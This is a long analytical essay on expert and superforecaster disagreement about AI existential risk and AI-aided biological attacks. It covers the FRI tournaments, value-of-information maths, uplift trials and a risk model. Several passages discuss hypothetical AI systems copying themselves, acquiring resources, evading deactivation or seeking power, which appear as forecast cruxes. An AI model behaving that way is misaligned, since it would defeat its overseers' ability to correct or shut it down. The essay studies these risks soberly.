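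Dropout made the selection bias worse. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and argued that experts who volunteer for such an odd project are unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Karger points out that selection could also have worked the other way. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, and three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the risks weren't real.

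Better specialists would have made the biology forecasts more credible, but they might not have been easier to persuade, because people usually have firm views about a subject they have spent a career on.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues offer a psychological explanation instead. When feedback is decades away, people can look for evidence that confirms their views with little risk of embarrassment. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding can also be explained without bias. As Karger says in the interview, an exponential curve looks almost flat near its start, so someone who expects explosive change later may sensibly predict little change now.

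Numbers this small may also not mean much. When FRI asked members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. After FRI showed the same people the odds of some other rare events, their median answer fell to one in 30 million. Some of them may have copied the scale of the examples, because when FRI removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number left. FRI hadn't tried this on experts or superforecasters, who should be harder to sway. But part of the hundredfold gap on extinction from engineered pathogens (1% versus 0.01%) could come from how people handle small probabilities rather than from their beliefs about pathogens.

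### Scoring the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
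| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but over all 38 questions the two groups were nearly equal in accuracy. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were more so. The experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

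Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Such rules do well when many questions are about rare events that then don't happen. Some of the scored questions were about bioweapons, where a few years without an incident prove little.

FRI hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks is therefore not a good reason to adopt the experts' estimates of extinction risk, although it is a reason to distrust anyone's confidence that AI will progress slowly.

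Karger had predicted a muddled result in 2024. He had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that they made similar short-run forecasts. When both sides give the same forecast, the outcome can't show which side is right about 2100. Morris concludes that some of the questions had failed as early warnings.

The same problem affects one of the next biology questions to resolve. Both groups expect about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the final count will do little to show which group was more accurate.

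## The 2023 collaboration between people worried and unworried about AI

FRI's next project concerned existential risk from AI, not uplift, but its method is relevant here. Its researchers found a way to measure how much resolving a crux would change one person's mind and how much closer it would bring two people who disagree.

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who thought AI could well destroy humanity this century and 11 who thought it almost certainly wouldn't. After eight weeks of argument, the two groups' median estimates of that risk still differed by a factor of more than 150. The best shared crux they found was whether an outside evaluator would find certain dangerous capabilities in AI systems by the end of 2030. On average, learning the answer would close about a twentieth of the gap.

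### Design

The groups argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or yearly world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) came from the 2022 tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and argued well for that forecast. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. FRI began recruiting them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, to suggest names.

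FRI wanted much closer engagement than the tournament had produced. It paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics had more to read, including a long series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls.

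Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. All but one would have an answer by about 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of existential catastrophe if it was.

### How far the estimates moved

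| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly become more worried. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

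Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and nobody in that group raised theirs. Three of the six credited policy events outside the project, as regulators and the public were starting to react to the recent release of GPT-4. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because this reaction made a slowdown in AI research look more likely. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had come to think that an AI takeover might stop short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. FRI had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the six would have changed their estimates anyway.

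Of the 22 participants, 15 changed their estimates for reasons other than correcting a typing error. That's a larger share than the 34% who reported a change of belief to Isch and colleagues, but changing a number is a much less demanding criterion.

In December 2025, the journal *Risk Analysis* published the peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration instead of the original's "potential and pitfalls".

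### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) measures how much one person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to another question. Suppose her current estimate of existential catastrophe is u, and she gives the crux a chance c of a yes. Her estimate will be u₁ if the answer is yes and u₀ if it is no. Then:

VOI = c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u)

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

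D measures how much worse her old estimate q would do than her new estimate p in log score, if p is right. Log score is a standard measure of accuracy based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The formula weights the difference in score for each answer by how likely she now thinks that answer is.

Take the earlier example from Rosenberg and colleagues, in which a yes (a 20% chance) would move someone from 25% to 6.2%, and a no would move her to 29.7%. The average is still 25%:

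0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

Using logarithms to base 10, a yes is worth about 0.0536 to her and a no about 0.0025:

VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127

This number means little on its own, so we can compare it with the VOI of a perfect oracle, which would tell her whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance, the oracle's VOI is about 0.244, and the crux's VOI is about 5% of that.

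Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they thought that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But D is almost nine times as large for the second move. The first move scores higher only when D is expressed as a percentage of what an oracle would be worth to each person (about 5% against 0.8%). These percentages are therefore a better guide than the raw scores when comparing sceptics with concerned participants.

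A question has no value of information (VOI) for a person if the answer wouldn't change their estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which contains the study's data and code, gives the example of a sceptic called Eve (all the participants' names are aliases). She put the chance of existential catastrophe at 3% and the chance of severe cyberattacks, many of them using AI, at 15%. If the attacks happened, her estimate of existential catastrophe would still be 3%.

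### Why small estimates can't be expected to rise much

The median sceptic started at 0.1%. Suppose she thought she had a 20% chance of ending up above 1%. Even if she would otherwise drop to zero, her expected estimate would be more than 0.2%, over twice her current estimate. She can't coherently put the chance of rising above 1% at more than 10%. In general, someone whose current estimate is u can't give more than a u/v chance of reaching v or higher.

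So a sceptic who expects to learn little from a question isn't necessarily closed-minded. She may be willing to multiply her estimate by ten if she sees the right evidence, but she has to think that evidence is unlikely to appear. Likewise, in biology, an expert who puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.1% must think it unlikely that a laboratory trial will raise that estimate above 1%, however good the trial is.

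The limit also applies to sceptics whose worry grows predictably. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes many previously unworried people becoming much more worried when a model such as GPT-4 is released. He grants that this can make sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so quickly, but if they had, they should have been more worried beforehand.

### What would change each group's mind

These are the median forecasts for several of the most informative questions, plus one about AI disasters. "If yes" and "if no" refer to the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

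| Question, resolving by about 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | If yes | If no | Sceptics: chance of yes | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| An outside evaluator finds dangerous autonomous capabilities | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
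| At least two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger | 5% | 17% | 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, possibly from a different person, so the two conditional estimates in each row may not average to the group's initial estimate.

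For both groups, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. Asking whether alignment researchers would do so was 2.43% as informative as an oracle for the median concerned participant and not informative at all for the median sceptic. Asking the same about superforecasters was 1.15% as informative as an oracle for the median sceptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant.

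Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating their peers' views as a signal than simply deferring to them. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too. One sceptic said the alignment researchers thought so differently from him that, if they changed their minds, that might not be a reason for him to change his. A crux based on peers' views also doesn't show what evidence to collect.

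Beyond these, the groups' top five questions did not overlap. The concerned group cared most about alignment and war. The sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies, and whether an AI system had sought power or influenced an election by itself.

Six questions had no informational value for the median member of either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, whether AI would write successful apps and academic articles, and whether the government would require testing before release. Another was whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down. Both groups thought the idea was important, but one concerned participant expected demonstrations to be so easy to produce that he wouldn't learn much from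 them.

People also differed within each group, so Rosenberg and colleagues found each participant's best question. The median participant's best question was worth 5.3% of an oracle in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. These figures are probably a little too high, because when each person answers dozens of questions, many of them in ten minutes, the highest score will sometimes be a fluke.

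An alarming event can also have a low value of information (VOI) if it is unlikely. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% after two escalating AI disasters, but gave those disasters only a 0.25% chance of happening. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. A government deciding what to watch for might care more about red flags than about VOI.

### Value of discrimination

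Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much closer two people expect to be once they know the answer. Suppose Alice's estimate is a and Bob's is b. The gap between them is what each would gain, in log score, by adopting the other's estimate if the other is right:

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD = G(a, b) − [m × G(a₁, b₁) + (1 − m) × G(a₀, b₀)]

Here a₁ and b₁ are their estimates after a yes, and a₀ and b₀ are their estimates after a no. They may disagree about how likely a yes is, so m is a compromise between their two probabilities. It is the square root of the product of their odds, converted back to a probability.

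If VOD is positive, the two people expect to end up closer together, and the question is a convergent crux. If VOD is negative, they expect to end up further apart, and the question is a divergent crux.

The best convergent crux was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could do three things: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. It was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both the quick and the in-depth version. The next best question came top for seven pairs.

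Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, were the median pair:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Their compromise chance of a yes is 22.2%. On the log measure, the expected gap falls by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues convert to about 1.2 of the 22.7 points. If we weight the two gaps in points, the reduction is closer to 1.0 point.

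A yes would move Blake and Yael further apart. They expect to converge only because a no is more likely and would make Yael less worried. But with Yael's own 31.5% probability of a yes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because her expected estimate has to equal her current one and Blake's hardly changes. The expected narrowing comes from giving some weight to Blake's lower probability of a yes.

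The most divergent crux was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates of AI risk. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, wouldn't change her estimate either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so Riley and Claire could expect to end up about three points further apart.

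Most of the expected convergence depends on the question about dangerous capabilities resolving no, which can't happen until the end of 2030. The question could resolve yes at any point before then.

Progress on other capabilities may do little to bring the groups together. The gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which the 2022 forecasters had thought unlikely, bears on a crux about whether AI would solve one of several famous open problems in mathematics. The sceptics had given that a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. But if AI did solve one, the median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant's would be 20% instead of 23.75%. The sceptics also thought it 70% likely that AI would reliably write long, bug-free programs by 2030, but the median sceptic's estimate was 0.12% whether or not it did.

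### Lethal technologies and misuse

None of the cruxes was specifically about biology. The closest was whether, in 2030, a panel of 20 top superforecasters would give at least a 90% chance that a technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100. An engineered pathogen might count, but so might other weapons, and the question doesn't specify who would have the technology or whether AI would have helped them.

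This was the sceptics' second most informative question about 2030, worth 0.45% of an oracle to the median sceptic. A yes would put the median sceptic's forecast at 0.75%, and a no would put it at 0.19%. Many sceptics thought extinction unlikely because it's hard to kill everyone, so evidence that somebody could do it would matter to them. The median concerned participant would stay at 25% either way. The question's VOD was zero for the median pair, although it was the best convergent crux for four of the 121 pairs.

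A biological attack aided by AI could also have counted toward the question about two AI disasters. The first disaster had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do $10 billion of damage. During the project, FRI clarified that an attack would count if a terrorist used AI to build a much more dangerous biological weapon than they could have built without it. But the forecasts cover every kind of AI disaster, so they don't show how much of the risk participants attributed to biology.

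A separate survey did ask about misuse. These are the medians for extinction by 2100:

| Cause of extinction | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People deliberately use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |

The groups' estimates differ by a factor of about 17 for misuse and about 600 for an AI that intends to kill everyone. The sceptics considered misuse the most likely of the three scenarios, while the concerned group considered it the least likely. The sceptics even gave a higher probability than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, to misuse causing a large fall in human well-being. People who disagree about whether AI will turn against humanity may therefore disagree much less about the risk of humans misusing it.

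### Four explanations for the disagreement

After the 2022 tournament, critics suggested that the groups hadn't engaged with each other enough to understand the arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for evidence of this in an end-of-project survey that asked participants to list the best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists matched fairly well. Both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone as an argument for the sceptics' side, and the difficulty of alignment as an argument for the concerned side.

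The sceptics' version of the concerned group's case notably left out the argument that humanity's survival would require many things to go right, as a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary of the study. Kahneman's protocol would also require asking participants whether the other side had understood them. FRI didn't ask this during the project, though some participants volunteered that the other side hadn't. The evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement seems "moderate", as Rosenberg and colleagues call it in one place, rather than "strong", as they call it in another.

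The two groups also had different expectations about the next few years, as the evaluator question shows (25% against 1%), but this doesn't seem to be the main cause of their disagreement. If it were, knowing the answers should bring them together, and the best crux closes only about 5% of the gap. A combination of cruxes might close considerably more, but FRI didn't ask for forecasts that assumed several surprising answers at once. Better questions may also exist. No single question is likely to settle such a large dispute, because if one were, the two sides would already be closer.

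The evidence better supports the idea that the two groups disagree about the longer run. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people and robots to lag behind. They also gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

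FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low average well-being.

| When a bad outcome occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years the groups' forecasts are close, at 40% and 30%, but similar forecasts can reflect very different expectations. One person may expect extinction in the 2050s and another widespread misery in the 2700s. Much of the convergence also comes from the broader definition rather than the longer period. Even before 2100, the groups' forecasts for these outcomes differ by a factor of less than five, compared with 250 for existential catastrophe at the start of the project.

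Participants also disagreed about what long-run changes would mean. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four thought it made no difference. Some took it as a sign that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while others took it as a sign that people had managed to control a powerful AI.

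The last explanation is that the groups have different worldviews. They disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments, and they also chose different starting points, so each could say that the other was making the extraordinary claim. Sceptics thought that humanity would die out only if a long list of things went wrong, while concerned participants thought that its survival depended on a long list of things going right. The concerned participants pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

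The evidence that the two groups differ in their general worldviews comes mostly from what participants wrote and said, and from each group's greater trust in its own kind of expert. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't test whether the same people reason differently about other subjects. Readers of its summary raised this objection too, arguing that if the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments only about AI, this isn't a general worldview and may be special pleading. Another reader suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, whatever their usual preference. A third replied that this might be so, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign.

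Another, simpler reason eight weeks of discussion changed so little is that the participants exchanged arguments, many of which they must have heard before, and ran no experiment that could have surprised them.

### Weaknesses in the study

The groups were small, and FRI chose their members for their opinions. This is reasonable for studying a disagreement, but it means the medians don't represent superforecasters or AI experts in general. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, while the concerned group consisted of domain experts, so we can't separate the effect of people's opinions about AI from that of their forecasting habits. Referral may have narrowed the concerned group further, since people who recommend each other often share assumptions.

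Open Philanthropy paid for the project, recommended participants and reading, and supplied a specialist for one of the question sessions. A panel of its researchers would also decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe or a disaster. None of this shows that it influenced the results, and its recommendations helped to answer the complaint that the tournament had lacked people who could make the case for concern. But a sceptic might reasonably want a more neutral panel.

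Some of the cruxes were vague, including the best one. On LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked what evading deactivation would involve. A system might only need to start new copies when someone shuts one down, or it might have to break into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. People may also imagine different events when they hear that an AI resisted being shut down. A worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture something that barely meets the definition. They could then give different forecasts even if they would react the same way to any particular event.

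The forecasts also changed when people had longer to think. FRI asked the evaluator question twice, with slightly different wording:

| | Concerned: chance of yes | If yes | If no | Sceptics: chance of yes | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick version | 40% | 20% | 12% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| In-depth version | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

Some of the difference may come from who answered, since not everybody forecast every question. But this question is a convergent crux because of how a no affects the concerned group's forecast, and that effect looks far smaller in the in-depth version. The question about two AI disasters changed even more. The concerned group's median forecast given a yes was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the in-depth version, so the same event went from raising the group's estimate of the risk to lowering it. Individual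 answers to the in-depth version ranged from 6% to 90%.

Participants never gave the "if no" estimates themselves. FRI calculated them from the other answers:

u₀ = (u − c × u₁) / (1 − c)

This guarantees that the two conditional estimates average back to the original, so their doing so isn't evidence that people were thinking coherently. Any mistake in the other answers also affects the estimate for a no. Suppose someone whose original estimate is 25% gives a crux a 50% chance and says that a yes would raise her estimate to 60%. The formula then puts her estimate after a no at −10%, which is impossible. FRI dropped 13 logically incoherent forecasts, about 2% of the total, but it couldn't detect careless answers that were coherent.

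Finally, people may not update as they say they will. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to change their estimates little, but during the same eight weeks, three of them lowered their estimates because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously.

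## How the two sides of the biology dispute stated their cruxes, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, FRI brought together the two sides of the dispute over AI and extinction, but nobody did the same for the biology dispute. Its two sides argued in print, through trials, reviews and a risk model. By late 2025 they had nonetheless divided the broad question of whether AI makes biological attacks more likely into several narrower ones, some of which researchers could test in a laboratory.

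### Trials that scored written plans

In a classroom exercise at MIT, three groups of three or four students with no scientific training questioned chatbots, and the organisers concluded that language models would make pandemic pathogens "widely accessible". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* points out that the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it couldn't show what the chatbots had added.

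Two larger trials made that comparison in early 2024. RAND recruited 45 people with varying experience of biology and language models, randomly assigned teams to use the internet with or without a language model, and scored their plans for a biological attack. Righetti reports that the three-person teams with only the internet scored 3.5 out of 9, or "problematic" on the scoring guide. The teams with a model didn't score significantly higher. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 had 100 participants, half with biology doctorates and half at undergraduate level, and also found no significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model the same year, but didn't say how many people took part or whether the difference was significant.

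People who were worried about AI had good reasons to discount these results. Forty-five people working in teams of three produce only about 15 plans, and a trial that small can easily miss a real effect. Even with 25 people in each group, a doubling from five successes without AI to ten with it would not be statistically significant. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, worked on all three 2024 studies, so any flaw in its approach could have affected them all. The results also applied only to the models available at the time. RAND's researchers called their findings exploratory and did not rule out that a more capable model would help.

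Sceptics liked the results better, but they didn't think a written plan was a good test of the danger. OpenAI agreed, writing that "information access alone is insufficient to create a biological threat". If the trials had found a large uplift, a sceptic could have replied that planning is the easy part. The trials were therefore not much of a crux for either side.

Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 had the same limitation. Participants worked in text on how to acquire a biological weapon, and Anthropic compared their scores with those of a group that had only the internet. Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Ho and Berg quote, that it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real uplift. It said it had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills to find out.

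### The sceptics' case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which appeared as a preprint in December 2024 and at the FAccT conference in 2025, is the fullest statement of the sceptical view from this period. Its 13 authors came from universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the language model developers Cohere and Mistral.

One skeptical paper described a biological attack as a series of steps: forming the intention, settling on an idea, turning it into genetic data, turning the data into a living organism, growing and testing the organism, and releasing it. A chatbot that supplies information helps mostly with the early steps. The trials of 2023 and 2024 tested only those steps, and the ones that used internet access as a baseline found no clear benefit. The paper identified no experiment linking better access to information with success at any later step, and concluded that popular concern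 about AI and biological weapons went beyond the evidence.

They reached a similar conclusion about specialised biological tools, which are AI models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Drug designers have found its predictions less useful than experimentally measured structures, and much of the data needed to improve such tools is expensive or proprietary. The tools also require considerable expertise. The authors therefore thought the risk from them came mainly from states and other sophisticated users.

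They asked researchers to study the whole chain, including materials, skills and facilities, and not only a model's knowledge. They also asked them to pay more attention to models built or adapted for biology than to general-purpose chatbots, and to measure whether access to information makes physical harm more likely, using proper controls and realistic conditions. They added that dismissing the risk altogether "would be irresponsible", and that they saw it as a future danger rather than an immediate one.

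The paper is right that the early trials showed little about real attacks, but the image of a chain can mislead. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an attacker who reaches any step has a 10% chance of completing it. The overall chance of success is 0.1%. If AI raises the chance of completing one step to 20%, the overall chance doubles to 0.2%, however hard the other two steps are. The sceptics would be correct that the risk is still low, as would the worried side in saying that it has doubled. The later steps would cancel the uplift only if the people whom AI helps had no chance of completing them.

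The two sides also agree on more than their tone suggests. The sceptics cite estimates that "only 30,000 people globally" have the necessary skills and access to materials. One of those estimates comes from earlier work by Righetti, who thinks the risk deserves to be taken seriously. The sceptics' paper also includes a table, adapted from a 2018 report by the US National Academies, that rates the barrier to recreating a known virus as medium and the barrier to designing a new pathogen as high. Righetti relies on the same report in judging that recreating a known virus is difficult but not impossible for a non-expert.

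A bigger difficulty is that researchers can test only parts of the chain, so somebody has to combine the results with estimates for the rest. If a sceptic will accept only an experiment on the whole chain, nobody can resolve that crux.

### Can AI put tacit knowledge into words?

Many sceptics put most weight on tacit knowledge. When OpenAI assessed its o1 model in late 2024, it concluded that the model did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because doing so takes hands-on laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace". Brent and McKelvey argue against this kind of reasoning in their RAND paper.

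*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, summarises Brent and McKelvey's argument about tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pass on by working together. They say that what biologists call tacit knowledge is a collection of separate abilities, such as choosing between alternatives or working out why something failed. If an AI model can explain each of these, they argue, tacit knowledge mostly stops being a barrier.

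Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for his 2011 attack. He had no scientific training and learned what he needed from the internet. He obtained the materials, did difficult chemical work and assembled a working device, and his notes show that he repeatedly had to solve problems his written sources hadn't prepared him for. Brent and McKelvey claim that this work was more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses.

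Breivik's case shows that a motivated amateur can sometimes replace an apprenticeship with reading and persistence. It is weaker evidence about AI, because he succeeded without a chatbot. If people like him can already teach themselves, AI would add little to their chances, and most of the uplift would have to come from helping less persistent people.

Brent and McKelvey also chose him because he succeeded, and we can't infer from a single success how often such attempts fail. Righetti cites a database of attempts by terrorists and other non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Individuals working alone succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts, including 10 of 48 attempts to obtain a biological agent. The true success rates could be lower, because failed attempts are less likely to become public. The rate for ordinary biological equipment could be higher, because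 some of the substances in the database were probably harder to get.

Success in chemistry also may not carry over far to biology. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. It tried several times to make biological weapons, failed, and turned to the nerve gas sarin, which it produced. The cult was working in the 1990s and had no AI to help it find its mistakes, so its failure doesn't refute Brent and McKelvey. But a comparison based on Breivik alone leaves out a case where the same organisation succeeded with chemistry and failed with biology.

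The definition of tacit knowledge is also a problem. If knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words, then whatever an AI model can explain was never a lasting barrier. The question is how much knowledge can't be put into words. Ho and Berg call the part that people learn with their hands somatic tacit knowledge. They suspect that sceptics overstate its importance, since virologists who discuss the risks of synthetic viruses call it important but don't put it first. But they accept that a text-based test can't measure it.

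The experts whom Righetti interviewed disagreed widely about who could recreate a virus. Some thought that even a biologist with a laboratory doctorate would struggle to do it outside their own speciality, while others thought that most beginners could do it with online resources and courses. The first group pointed out that new students need months to do laboratory work reliably, even under supervision, and that learning to handle a pipette properly can take weeks. The second replied that many of the standard case studies are from the 1980s and 1990s, and that methods have become simpler since. Several experts also stressed that some beginners may need years while others learn quickly, and that a few quick learners may matter more to the risk than the average student.

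### What the companies' evaluations left out

In June 2025 Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. Question-and-answer tests that a computer can mark made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored near the maximum on most of the published tests, though not on the Virology Capabilities Test. Ho and Berg doubted the value of some of these tests. In one, a model must find errors that the test's designers inserted into a published protocol, but a real attacker could read the correct version.

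The other evaluations were harder to judge because the companies published so few details. Some of the secrecy was probably meant to avoid helping attackers, but Ho and Berg didn't think this explained all of it, because companies often left out harmless information, such as the range of possible scores. Companies also have an incentive to test lightly, since an alarming result creates extra work and delay. Four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they ran such evaluations.

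Ho and Berg then asked whether the evaluations addressed the objections of the people most sceptical about AI and biological weapons. They found that text-based tests can't show whether someone has acquired the necessary hand skills, and barely address whether an attacker could get access to a laboratory. Defenders of the evaluations can reply that plenty of people have laboratory access already, or that an attacker may need less equipment than virologists suppose. Ho and Berg thought these replies reasonable but unproven. They called for trials in which people do physical laboratory work with and without AI. Because such trials are expensive, they suggested running them at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every new model.

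They concluded that the existing evaluations were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4. These judgements are compatible because Anthropic was asking whether it could rule the danger out, and weak evidence is a reason for safeguards if that is the question. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* instead examines whether anyone has shown that the danger exists, and on that question weak evidence is a reason to wait. Its conclusion opens with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The concerned and sceptical participants in FRI's 2023 project disagreed in much the same way about which side was making the extraordinary claim, which a laboratory trial can't settle.

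### From a test result to a risk

Suppose someone runs a physical trial and finds a clear uplift. The sceptics' chain still leaves open how much more likely an epidemic has become. Righetti's model tries to answer this for attacks by one to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. It multiplies six factors:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people who could afford the equipment.
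- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered.
- O is the share of those people who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside a trial, such as getting materials, setting up a laboratory and avoiding the police.
- R is the share who would actually try in a given year, which he defines as putting in at least a month of effort.
- E is the chance that a released virus would kill at least 10,000 people.
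- D is the number of deaths if it did.

The first five factors give the yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti estimates them separately for three groups of people, before and after a hypothetical AI system passes two tests. In the first, a three-month randomised trial, the system raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. In the second, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel scores at 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale, twice the internet-only teams' score.

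These are his central estimates, with the products worked out. Where a row has two figures, the second is for the AI scenario. (His tables give both 26% and 33% for the practical obstacles in the two larger groups. The calculation here uses 33%.)

| | Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | Science graduates | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who could afford it (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
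| Could make the virus (L) | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
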